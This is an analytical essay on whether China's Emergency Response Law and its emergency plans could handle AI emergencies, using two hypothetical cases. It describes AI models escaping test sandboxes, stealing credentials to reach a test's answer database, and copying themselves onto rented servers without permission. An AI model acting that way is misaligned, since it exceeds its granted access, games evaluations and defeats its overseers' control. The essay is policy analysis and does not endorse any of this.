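# China's Emergency Response Law and national emergency plans as a framework for AI emergencies

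## What Chinese emergency law covers and what an AI emergency would be

The Emergency Response Law (the Law) is China's general statute on emergencies. It governs officials' work before, during and after events such as floods, factory explosions, epidemics and riots. The Law dates from 2007, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted a thorough revision on 28 June 2024. China Daily (2024) reported that the revision would take effect on 1 November of that year. Many emergency plans operate under the Law, headed by the National Overall Emergency Plan of February 2025 (the 2025 Overall Plan).

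The 2025 Overall Plan mentions artificial intelligence only once, listing "artificial intelligence security" among many things for officials to monitor. Whether China's emergency system could cope with an AI that had escaped human control, or with a published model that turned out to help people build weapons, therefore depends mostly on rules written for other dangers.

### Emergency incidents and the four phases

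The Law's basic concept is the emergency incident (*tufa shijian*). Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024) defines it as a natural disaster, accident, public health incident or public security incident that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and calls for emergency measures. The 2024 revision kept this definition word for word from article 3 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2007).

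To meet the definition, an event must be sudden, cause or be capable of causing serious harm to society, and require emergency measures, which presumably excludes trouble that ordinary administration can handle. It must also belong to one of the four categories. The last category, public security incidents, includes crime, terrorism, mass unrest and financial shocks.

The phrase "or may cause" in Article 2 extends the definition of an emergency incident to events that have not yet hurt anyone. However, an AI event that fitted none of the four listed categories would not be an emergency incident, however alarming, because the list is closed and has no entry for "other incidents". Article 2 does not specify how sudden or serious an event must be.

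The same article applies the Law to four phases of work, each with its own chapter: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. At a chemical plant, prevention would mean inspecting the tanks and writing a plan for a leak. Monitoring and warning would mean gas sensors and an alert to the neighbours. Response would mean evacuation and firefighting, and recovery would mean compensation, rebuilding and an inquiry into the cause. The Law also applies before any emergency occurs. For example, Article 35 requires every organisation to assess its own sources of danger regularly (Wei, 2024, *Emergency Response Law (Revision)*). That duty should therefore apply to AI companies, though this is an inference from the text.

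The phases carry over to AI fairly easily on paper. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes an emergency guide for generative AI services that follows the same four phases. TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the guide in September 2025. The paper's own proposal is for the early phases. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of danger. The paper compares this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Emergency law has to provide for both prevention and response, and response is the less familiar of the two for AI.

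The Law also gives way to more specific statutes. Under article 2, the Law on Infectious Diseases and similar laws take precedence in public health incidents, and the general Law fills the gaps. Cao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls that early in the COVID-19 outbreak local governments struggled to work out which of the two statutes to apply. China has no comparable emergency statute for AI. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that a senior Foreign Ministry official announced in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Until that research leads to a law, an AI emergency would presumably be handled under the general Law and any cybersecurity rules that applied.

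### From the Law to the plans

The Law creates duties and powers, and the plans set out who acts on them and in what order. Under article 26, as Wei reproduces it, the State Council (China's central government) draws up the overall plan and organises special plans, each covering one type of emergency across several agencies. Ministries write departmental plans for their own fields, and local governments write plans for their areas. Article 28 requires a plan to specify the chain of command, warning arrangements, the procedure for handling the incident, supporting resources and recovery steps. It also requires the body that wrote a plan to revise it when circumstances change.

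The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the 2025 Overall Plan. According to the full text in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, the plan governs how the central leadership handles the most serious incidents, and it guides everyone else's work. It repeats the Law's definition of an emergency incident and leaves most operating detail to the plans beneath it. The special and departmental plans set even the conditions for starting a national response. A hazard without its own plan is therefore covered by little more than the general principles.

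The one mention of AI, "artificial intelligence security", is in section 3.2.1 of the 2025 Overall Plan, which lists subjects to monitor. The list also includes the weather, forests, the sea, the movement of people, unusual financial activity and network data security, so being on it does not make something a type of emergency. The plan classifies incidents in section 1.3, which does not mention AI. Zhang and colleagues therefore go further than the text when they take the mention as evidence that China "classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters". The entry does show that the leadership wants officials to look out for early signs of trouble from AI, but it does not specify who should act on those signs or how.

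### Loss of control and dangerous capability

Two kinds of AI event are worth keeping apart, because they would strain the system in different places.

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Both conditions must hold, so a chatbot that ignores an instruction but shuts down when its operator turns it off has only malfunctioned. The main concern is agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs, using accounts and sending messages.

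Chinese regulators use the term "loss of control" for a very wide range of risks. Joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 list "operational loss of control" alongside everyday security problems such as data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. The AI safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, does not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, the September 2025 version added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence as the first step of that scenario. The two ends of this range call for rather different plans, so an emergency planner has to decide which one to plan for.

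Incidents at the milder end of the range have already happened. In July 2026 the American company OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and entered another firm's servers. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, called it what people had long feared and blamed America's market-led approach to AI. But a month later, The Straits Times reports, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so the problem does not seem limited to American AI.

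A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a model that could cause mass harm if somebody used it. The standard example is substantial help with building a biological weapon. A model can be dangerous in this way even when it does exactly what its user asks. Chinese specialists take the danger seriously. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, examines how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse advanced models. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed "red lines" that a model should not cross. One of them, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents.

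How bad such a discovery is depends heavily on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon. If the company has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who downloaded them can keep running and altering their copy, whatever the company does next. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

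### Two hypothetical cases

**Case A.** A company in Hangzhou runs an AI agent that copies itself, without permission, to rented servers in three Chinese provinces and abroad. The copies keep working, but nobody has died.

**Case B.** A developer publishes a model's weights, then finds that the model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. Nobody has yet used the model for that purpose.

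Neither case would count as a catastrophe for Zhang and colleagues, who reserve the word for events on the scale of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. By the time either one reached that scale, the best chance of stopping it would probably have passed, so the cases are useful for examining whether the system would act earlier.

Case A fits article 2's definition of an emergency fairly well. The copying is sudden, and finding and shutting down the copies quickly, in several places at once, seems to require emergency measures. Whether the case meets the test of serious social harm is less certain. None has occurred, and whether it *may* occur depends on what the copies are doing and can do, which the company itself might not know in the first hours. Some copies are also abroad, where Chinese officials cannot simply order a data centre to switch off a machine. Article 14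 of the Law provides for cooperation with foreign governments and international organisations on emergencies, but only in a single general sentence.

Case B is harder to classify because of the word "suddenly". The possible harm is grave enough, but the model had its dangerous ability from the day of its deliberate release, and the only change since then is that somebody noticed. An official who reads the definition literally could reasonably object that no incident has taken place. One could answer that a cracked dam has usually been cracked for some time before anyone notices, and that the Law covers prevention and monitoring so that officials can deal with such dangers. On that view, the Law covers Case B whether or not it is already an incident, though officials might be able to use only the milder powers of the early phases. The powers of the response phase would also be limited here,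 because no order can bring back files that thousands of people may have copied.

These conclusions are inferences from the wording of article 2, and a Chinese official might read it differently. They also don't address whether either event would belong to one of the four categories, as required, which is a harder question in both cases.

### What China's leaders have asked for

China's leaders have asked for an emergency system for AI. On 25 April 2025, two months after the release of the 2025 Overall Plan, the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to the official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Party leader Xi Jinping called for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The Law uses the same vocabulary for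 its middle phases. Most of the summary, however, concerns chips, software, data, talent and winning the lead in the technology, and only one paragraph covers risk.

Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026 in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time to keep AI "always under human control", whereas the aim in the 2025 summary was safety, reliability and controllability. Near the end, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to "forestall loss of control" must improve. He was addressing other governments about what all countries should do, so the speech does not amount to an instruction to Chinese ministries. Still, fifteen months after the Politburo session, he was describing an emergency system for AI as something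 to build.

The idea predates both speeches. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, who in 2023 asked for effective warning and response mechanisms and for humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI, compiled its list to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection leans that way.

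The starkest statement came in November 2026, in a *Qiushi* essay under the byline Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November as a separate article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), which suggests that the editors did not consider it a mistake.

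It is hard to judge from outside how much official weight the essay carries. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. The same post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown. Beijing's main fears may also lie elsewhere. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column, argues that the leadership worries less about rogue agents than about people using AI to tear society apart. When the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI that September, the danger he described was that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Officials with those fears would probably recognise an AI-driven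 riot or a foreign cyberattack as an emergency well before they recognised Case A or Case B.

The most useful part of the essay for emergency planning is Qing's argument that risks of this sort cross borders too fast for any single country to handle. Qing gives the example of several flaws discovered in 2026 in open-source models used around the world. The same defect hurt companies in dozens of countries, and governments lost time containing the damage because they had different rules on what to report, when to act and what to disclose. Qing does not name a Chinese agency that would take charge if something similar began in Hangzhou.

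## How the emergency system was built, from SARS to the 2025 plan

Before 2003, China had laws and plans for particular hazards but no general system for emergencies. The government began to build one after the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new kind of pneumonia that infected more than 5,300 people in the country and killed 349. Officials had concealed the outbreak for months, and the government wrote much of the law and planning that followed to try to fix the faults that the concealment had exposed. It made further changes after later disasters.

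### The SARS cover-up

SARS probably first appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. According to the US Institute of Medicine's workshop report *Learning from SARS* (2004), a team of experts investigated the disease and sent its findings to the provincial health bureau on 27 January. The document was marked "top secret", so only top provincial health officials could open it, and none was available for three days. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but few health workers noticed it because most were on holiday for Chinese New Year. Because the findings were secret, Guangdong's health authorities also could not discuss them with other provinces. When a Beijing hospital admitted northern China's first SARS patient on 2 March, its doctors knew little about the disease.

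The law made it safer to stay silent about an outbreak than to disclose it. Under the regulations on state secrets, an outbreak was secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who spoke first risked punishment for leaking. The infectious diseases law of 1989 listed the diseases that local officials had to report, and atypical pneumonia was not on the list. The law allowed additions but didn't specify how to make them, and the ministry did not add SARS until mid-April. Something similar could happen with AI, since an official reluctant to report a new kind of incident could point out that it isn't on the present Law's closed list of categories.

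Beijing's city authorities hid the scale of the outbreak from the Party leadership and the public because they feared disturbing the annual session of the National People's Congress. Military hospitals kept their figures from the Ministry of Health. On 2 April the State Council, relying on the ministry's briefing, declared that SARS was under effective control. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, then emailed two television stations to accuse the health minister of lying. Neither station followed up, but *Time* magazine published the story online on 9 April.

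The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, met on 17 April and warned officials against covering up cases. Three days later the leadership dismissed the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong. By one estimate, the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials by the end of May. The Institute of Medicine report says that lower levels of government had not responded seriously to the State Council's meeting on 2 April, but that the Standing Committee's meeting mobilised the whole system. This difference helps to explain why the Party's name later appeared on the national emergency plan.

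Secrecy was only one cause of the crisis. The experts' document had not mentioned that the disease seemed highly contagious, and Canada, which had no comparable censorship, also struggled to control SARS. Still, because of the concealment, hospitals lost weeks they could have used to prepare.

### One plan, three systems

Chinese officials call the repair programme *yi an san zhi*, or "one plan, three systems". Shan Chunchang, who led the State Council's group of emergency experts, traces it in *建设现代化应急管理体系的思考* to the leadership's review of what had gone wrong with SARS. The phrase is hard to translate because two of the Chinese terms for the "systems" can both be translated as "institutions". *Public Health Emergency Command System of China* (2021), a Chinese study, translates the phrase as "one contingency plan and three sets of institutions", which hides the differences between the three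 systems.

The *plan* (*yu'an*) is a document that assigns tasks in advance of an emergency. The *institutions* (*tizhi*) are the bodies in charge and the lines of authority between them. These lines were poor in 2003, when the Ministry of Health could not give orders to Beijing's city government or to the 16 of the capital's 175 hospitals that belonged to the army. *Mechanisms* (*jizhi*) are the working procedures that connect those bodies, such as monitoring, warning and reporting. If a report sits unopened for three days, the mechanisms have failed, even if every office has clear responsibilities. *Law* (*fazhi*) supplies the duties and powers, including a duty to report a previously unknown disease.

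The government worked on all of these at once, but the plans came first. *Research progress and application of emergency plans in China* (Xiong, Lv and colleagues, 2023) dates the effort to July 2003, when the State Council's General Office set up a working group on plans for public emergencies. By 2005 the group had basically established today's hierarchy of plans, which extends down to individual enterprises. Every province had written its own plan before the national one appeared.

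The State Council published the first overall plan on 8 January 2006, though officials date it to 2005, the year of the decision that put it into force. It already had the four categories of emergency and four grades of severity that China uses today. According to China Daily's *Emergency response guidelines announced* (2006), officials had to report incidents of the top two grades to the State Council within four hours, and anyone who covered up an incident would face punishment. By then SARS was one of several concerns, and the newspaper also mentioned bird flu, mine accidents and contaminated drinking water from the previous few months.

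In April 2006 the State Council set up an office to coordinate emergency work across the four categories. CECC's *State Council Circular Establishes Emergency Response Office* (2006) links the government's interest partly to rising numbers of protests and riots. CECC is a US government commission that monitors human rights in China, so it had reason to look for that motive. But the circular did make the new office responsible for "mass incidents", the official term for such unrest. The system therefore served from early on to control unrest as well as to protect the public from disasters.

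### The Law of 2007

The statute took longer. A publicity guide for officials, *《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》宣传要点*, dates the start of drafting to May 2003, during the SARS epidemic. The drafters studied the emergency laws of more than ten countries, including the United States, Russia, Germany and Japan. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress discussed the bill at three sessions and adopted it on 30 August 2007.

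China had a national emergency plan for more than a year before it had a general emergency statute, so the government does not have to wait for an AI law before writing an AI emergency plan.

The Law turned much of the earlier work into legal duties. In the official English text of the NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007), article 17 already requires plans to be written and kept up to date. Article 39 forbids anyone who reports an emergency from delaying, falsifying or concealing information, an obvious response to the SARS outbreak of 2003. Article 7 makes the county government where an emergency occurs responsible for the first response. County officials had been among those with the most to lose from bad news, and a legal ban on concealment does not remove their incentive to hide it. The Institute of Medicine report had already warned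 that holding officials personally accountable for local SARS cases made them more likely to lie.

### The Ministry of Emergency Management

The 2007 system still had no ministry of its own. In 2008, a snow disaster in southern China and the Wenchuan earthquake showed the system's weaknesses, and Xiong and colleagues report that the government responded with new guidelines and policies. A policy brief on the "one plan, three systems" framework, summarised in PreventionWeb's *The disaster and emergency management system in China*, recommended that a single department coordinate the government's work before, during and after disasters.

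The government created the Ministry of Emergency Management in 2018, as part of a wider reorganisation of the state. The ministry took over the duties of the work-safety regulator and the State Council's emergency office, along with other ministries' responsibilities for disaster relief, flood control, and forest and earthquake emergencies. The State Council's *“十四五”国家应急体系规划* (2021), its emergency plan for 2021 to 2025, describes how the fire brigades left the police and the forest firefighters left the armed police to form a single national fire and rescue force. It also records the creation of a national mine safety agency.

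The ministry handles natural disasters and industrial accidents, a narrower remit than its name suggests. The National Health Commission kept disease outbreaks, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, kept crime, terrorism and unrest. Section 2.1 of the 2025 Overall Plan confirms this division and adds two more authorities. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment coordinates the response to environmental emergencies, and the Party's central cyberspace office, which also operates as the Cyberspace Administration of China, handles incidents involving cybersecurity, network data and information security.

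Judging by the text of the plan, the cyberspace office seems more likely than the Ministry of Emergency Management to take charge if an AI agent escaped human control, at least while the harm was confined to computer systems. This is an inference, since section 2.1 does not assign AI to anyone. If the agent shut down a power station or a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, several of these authorities, including the ministry, would have grounds to take charge.

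Dividing emergencies among specialized agencies makes some sense, since a fire officer would be little help with malicious code and an epidemiologist little help with a landslide. But SARS crossed agency boundaries, and a senior health official admitted at the time that the Ministry of Health had to negotiate with other departments before anything could be done. The 2018 reform removed some of those boundaries for floods and fires but left most of them in place for the kind of event AI might cause.

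### From COVID-19 to the revised Law

Information again failed to flow during COVID-19, and the pandemic prompted the next reforms. In April 2020 the legislature adopted a special programme to fix the "gaps, weaknesses, and shortcomings" that the pandemic had exposed in public health law. Changhao Wei (2024), in the *June 2024* issue of the newsletter NPC Observer Monthly, counts the revision of the Emergency Response Law among the programme's three most important projects, alongside the laws on infectious diseases and border quarantine.

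The first draft reached the Standing Committee in December 2021. The State Council's explanation, *关于修订〈中华人民共和国突发事件应对法〉的说明*, lists six problems. Institutional reform had left the Law out of date on who was in charge, and weak rules on reporting and publishing information made both slower and less accurate. Supplies and other support were inadequate, as was the general capacity to manage emergencies. The Law made too little use of volunteers and other groups outside government. It also protected the rights of individuals and organisations so vaguely that officials could easily infringe them.

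The second draft came in December 2023. Wei's comparison of the drafts shows several changes that favour people subject to emergency measures. The 2021 draft had allowed governments to expropriate property as well as requisition it. The 2023 draft allowed only requisition, which means temporary use followed by return, and limited it to things such as equipment, premises and vehicles. It also added a commitment to respect human rights and narrowed the ban on spreading false information about an emergency to cover only intentional spreading. The final text kept all of these changes.

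Both drafts were titled "Emergency Response and Management Law", but the Standing Committee kept the old title when it adopted the revision in June 2024. It also removed the added word "management" from most of the articles. The change seems to have made little practical difference, because the definition of an emergency and the four phases of work are the same under either title. The second chapter is still called "Management and Command System", a heading that gained the word "command" only in the 2023 draft.

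Some provisions in the final law respond to the pandemic. During COVID-19, local authorities used "health codes", phone-based passes that people needed to travel or enter buildings, and some leaked or abused the data. Article 85 now bars officials from using personal information gathered in an emergency for any other purpose and requires them to destroy it afterwards, with exceptions for evidence and investigations. Article 10 requires measures to fit the scale of the danger and to be adjusted promptly as the situation changes. Wei calls such changes laudable but doubts that officials would follow them faithfully in a real emergency, given some of the drastic measures taken during COVID-19.

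None of the six problems concerned new technology. Legislators were mainly fixing weaknesses that COVID-19 had exposed, though the revision also extended and tidied the system and applies to every kind of emergency.

### What the 2025 plan changed

The 2005 overall plan stayed in force until the 2025 Overall Plan replaced it. The biggest change is that the Party's Central Committee issued the new plan jointly with the State Council, which had issued the first one alone. Xinhua's *China issues emergency response plan* (2006) had described the State Council as "the highest organ in the management of emergency response". Under the 2025 plan, the Central Committee and the State Council jointly decide how to deal with the most serious incidents, and the heads of the local Party committee and the local government jointly lead the command at each lower level. Responders at the scene can also form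 a temporary Party organisation.

The statute, by contrast, leaves the overall plan to the State Council, and article 19 has the State Council decide on the most serious emergencies under the premier's leadership. Article 4 reconciles the statute with the plan by placing all emergency work under the Party's leadership, a principle that the general provisions of the 2007 Law did not mention. The new plan describes how things already worked in 2003, judging by what it took to make local governments report SARS. The change could help in an AI emergency, because a joint order from the Party and the government would reach the police, the army, the cyberspace office and a provincial leadership at once, and none of them could easily decline it. But the response would also depend heavily on how quickly the news reached the top leaders, which was the problem in Beijing during SARS.

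The new plan's opening section also calls for "worst-case" thinking. Under Section 3.3.2, officials are to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary, so as to bring them under control quickly. No phrase in the plan fits a loss-of-control event better. In Case A, the self-copying agent, an official who wanted to act early could cite it to a colleague who thought the matter too minor. But the provision is about raising a response level, and it does not supply the missing conditions for starting a national response when a hazard has no plan of its own.

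The list of dangers has also grown. Two years before the new plan, Xiong and colleagues published an account of the four categories that listed industrial, transport and equipment accidents and environmental damage under "accidents", with no mention of computers. The 2025 plan adds cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents to that category. It also extends monitoring to objects in space and to AI, in the entry discussed earlier. The cyber additions came late, since China had used the internet heavily for most of the twenty years between the two plans, but the leadership added the AI entry before any AI disaster had occurred anywhere.

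### Whether reform comes only after disasters

Judging by this history, China seems to rebuild its emergency system after a disaster and rarely before one. Several scholars say something similar. *The public health emergency management system in China*, a study of the years 2002 to 2012 by Sun, Xu and colleagues, describes a fragile system that the government strengthened forcefully after SARS. An essay in Singapore Management University's City Perspectives likewise treats SARS as a crisis that created an opportunity for reform. The Institute of Medicine report attributes the pattern to local governments passing difficult problems upwards to avoid responsibility for them. So many problems then compete for the leaders' attention that a health problem often takes priority over economic growth only after a large outbreak.

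If that explanation is right, early action on AI is less likely, because the leadership also values AI as a source of growth. But these studies are mostly about public health, and they start with SARS or just before it, so it is unsurprising that they find reform came after a disaster.

The longer record is more mixed. Xiong and colleagues trace emergency plans for single hazards to the late 1980s. By the mid-1990s the State Council had a national plan for destructive earthquakes. The commission in charge of the defence industry had also led work on a national nuclear emergency plan, while nuclear power companies wrote plans for their own plants. In 1998 the State Council adopted a disaster reduction plan that ran to 2010. According to its successor, *国家综合减灾“十一五”规划*, China had by then passed more than 30 laws and regulations on hazards such as floods, fires and earthquakes. Because these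 hazards were familiar, much of this work presumably drew on earlier disasters, but China did not wait for another disaster before doing it.

The nuclear plan is a better counter-example, and the most relevant one for AI. China's nuclear power industry was only a few years old in the mid-1990s, and no Chinese power reactor had suffered a disaster, but the authorities planned ahead for one. They had a dangerous technology with few operators, a government body responsible for it, and a foreign accident, Chernobyl, to learn from.

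More recent examples are weaker. *China to enhance capability of addressing public safety risks* (2017) summarises a State Council circular of July 2017 that promised a prevention system by 2020, with risk evaluations, alarms and a database of major risks. The system was to cover public health and cybersecurity as well as natural disasters. The circular planned ahead, but COVID-19 arrived around the deadline and exposed serious gaps. The Ministry of Emergency Management is harder to classify. No single disaster led to its creation, but it responded to complaints about coordination that followed earlier disasters.

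The claim therefore holds fairly well for the general framework (the 2005 overall plan, the Law and its revision), but not for single-hazard plans, which China has repeatedly written in advance. On that record, it would be normal for the cyberspace office to draw up an AI emergency plan before any catastrophe, but unusual for China to redesign the Law around AI before one. Even a plan written early might not cover the early stages of an emergency. According to the brief that PreventionWeb summarises, most Chinese plans concentrated on responding to events and neglected preparation and recovery.

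The government has since promised to change that emphasis. In June 2026 the State Council released its emergency plan for 2026 to 2030. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) reports that the plan aims to make "pre-emptive prevention" the model of governance by the end of the decade. The tasks in Xinhua's summary concern workplace safety and disaster prevention and relief, which are the Ministry of Emergency Management's fields. The summary does not mention AI as a hazard.

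## Which of the four legal categories an AI event would fall into

An AI event has to fit one of the Law's four categories to count as an emergency incident, but the Law only names the categories. Section 1.3 of the 2025 Overall Plan describes them, without mentioning AI. Case A, the self-copying agent, still fits one of the categories fairly well. Case B, the published model that helps novices towards a biological weapon, does not fit any of them well until somebody tries to use it.

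### What the plan puts in each category

*Natural disasters* are mainly floods and droughts, severe weather, earthquakes, geological and marine disasters, biological disasters, and forest and grassland fires.

*Accidents* include workplace accidents in industry, mining and commerce, transport accidents, oil spills at sea, failures of public facilities and equipment, nuclear accidents, fires and environmental damage. The category also includes cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents, so a large hack counts as an "accident" in Chinese emergency planning even if it was deliberate.

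*Public health incidents* include outbreaks of infectious disease, clusters of unexplained illness, mass poisonings, food and drug safety incidents, and animal epidemics. *Public security incidents* include crime, terrorism, mass unrest, ethnic and religious incidents, financial shocks, and incidents involving foreigners or foreign countries.

Officials cannot add a fifth category, but they can put an unlisted event into one of the existing four because the list of events under each category is open. Each list begins with the words "mainly includes". The lists of natural disasters and accidents end with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on". The public health list ends with any other incident that seriously affects people's lives and health, and the public security list ends with any other sudden incident that affects the stability of markets or society.

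Short summaries tend to omit the cyber entries. CGTN (2025), China's English-language state broadcaster, gave only industrial and transport examples of accidents, so a reader relying on that list would probably look for AI under another category.

The category affects who takes charge and what they can do. The table below follows articles 3, 63, 73 and 74 of the Law and sections 1.3 and 2.1 of the plan.

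| Category | Severity grades | Colour warnings | Emergency powers | Coordinating authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster | Four grades | Yes, if officials can foresee it | Article 73 | Ministry of Emergency Management |
| Accident | Four grades | Yes, if officials can foresee it | Article 73 | The Party's central cyberspace office for cyber, data and information incidents; the Ministry of Emergency Management for workplace accidents; the Ministry of Ecology and Environment for pollution |
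| Public health incident | Four grades | Yes, if officials can foresee it | Article 73 | National Health Commission |
| Public security incident | Separate rules | No | Article 74 | Ministry of Public Security |

The public security category differs most from the others. It has its own grading rules, no colour-coded warnings, and powers written mainly for violence and disorder.

### How English-language writers read the AI entry

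English-language sources often claim that China now lists AI beside earthquakes as a potential disaster. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, describes AI security as listed "alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster". Zhang and colleagues more carefully write that the plan places AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases on a list of areas requiring "mass monitoring and prevention". They infer that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI.

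Both are describing section 3.2.1 of the 2025 Overall Plan, which lists 22 subjects for officials to monitor, with earthquakes third and AI security last. The monitoring is meant to find early signs of anything that could lead to an emergency incident, so the drafters evidently thought that AI could lead to one. The entry also seems deliberate. Three days after the plan's release, a Politburo study session on public safety named AI alongside disaster prevention, workplace safety, and food and drug safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The common reading is right on these points.

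It goes too far in treating a list of things to monitor as a list of disasters, since the list also includes the movement of people. The phrase that Zhang and colleagues quote, "mass monitoring" (*qunce qunfang*), means monitoring by ordinary people. The plan calls for combining this with professional monitoring for everything on the list, so the phrase does not indicate special vigilance toward AI.

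The entry also doesn't indicate what scale of harm the drafters had in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so "artificial intelligence *anquan*" could cover a leak of chatbot records as easily as a rogue AI agent. Zhang and colleagues may well be right that Chinese officials worry about AI catastrophes, but documents that directly discuss loss of control and weapons are better evidence of that concern.

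The Strategist's headline matches the text of the 2025 Overall Plan less closely. A crisis plan would need to specify who takes command and what triggers the response, and the Overall Plan specifies neither for AI. The national guidelines The Strategist also mentions are TC260's guide for companies that provide generative AI services, not a government plan for a national crisis.

Concordia AI, which follows Chinese AI policy closely, more accurately describes AI as one of the risks that require monitoring, and treats the entry as a sign that AI is entering emergency planning. However, its report that the Politburo session classified AI risks under "public security" could mislead readers looking for AI's legal category, because that is also the usual English name for the Law's fourth category. The session's heading also covers floods and food safety, so it cannot be the fourth category, *shehui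 anquan*, which the Law reserves for crime and unrest. The Politburo was presumably using the broader term *gonggong anquan*, which appears in article 1 of the Law and is closer to "public safety".

Later policy documents have given AI more prominence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that AI safety entered China's Five-Year Plan for the first time that year. But a Five-Year Plan sets the policy agenda and does not change the lists in section 1.3.

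### Natural disasters and accidents

Neither case is plausibly a natural disaster. A company built the self-copying agent and switched it on, even if the agent then spreads without anyone intending it, much like a swarm of locusts. The entry for "biological disasters" does not seem to cover Case B, because it is listed with floods and wildfires and presumably refers to pests and similar threats, not to weapons.

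Case A can reasonably be classed as an accident, because the closest real event, the escape of an OpenAI model in July 2026, closely resembled a cybersecurity incident. 央视新闻's *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026), a Chinese state television report carrying a safety notice from the Ministry of State Security, describes the steps. The model found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. It worked out that the AI platform Hugging Face probably held data related to its test, then stole credentials and broke into the database that stored the answers. It carried out tens of thousands of operations without any human instruction. It was new for such an incident to involve no human hacker, but an investigator could describe every step in ordinary hacking terms.

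The cyberspace office also seems to regard loss of control as part of its field. At a press conference for China's cybersecurity week in September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the office's cybersecurity bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk. One was that leaps in model capability were overturning the traditional approach to security and that extreme loss-of-control risks had begun to appear (钛媒体, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026).

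The best argument on the other side comes from The Strategist, although it concerns Australian rules. Australia defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. The Strategist argues that when a model evades its operator and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's autonomous behaviour, not from a compromised system. In Case A, for example, the agent copies itself to rented servers, so it might not break into anything.

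This objection is weaker in China than in Australia. The model's weights are data, and in Case A they left the company's systems without permission, which looks like a breach of confidentiality even under the Australian definition. The Chinese list of accidents is also open-ended. Chinese standard-setters already use cybersecurity tools to classify AI incidents. TC260's guide has ten types of incident, which Zhang and colleagues trace to GB/T 20986-2023, an existing national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. An official who had to classify Case A quickly would probably call it a cybersecurity incident, though one who preferred to do nothing could still object that nobody had attacked a network.

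Case B fits the accident category much less well, because nobody has hacked anything and the software works as its developer intended. The Strategist makes the same point about an AI system that coaches users through making biological weapons, which involves no breach of any system or data.

China's broader idea of information security partly answers this. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the ten types in TC260's guide include "content security breaches" as well as data leaks and cyberattacks. If harmful output is a security matter in itself, a chatbot giving out instructions for a weapon could count as an information security incident even if nobody hacked it. But the guide covers services that a company operates, and in Case B strangers are running the weights on their own machines, and nobody has yet obtained the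 harmful content.

### Public health and public security

Case A would be a public health incident only if the copies interfered with something like a hospital's systems. Case B fits the category better, because the public health list covers any other incident that seriously affects people's lives and health, and a biological weapon would do that. Treating Case B as a public health incident also has a practical advantage, because the health authorities know more about pathogens than the cyberspace office does and could better judge how dangerous the model's advice is and which medical supplies to prepare.

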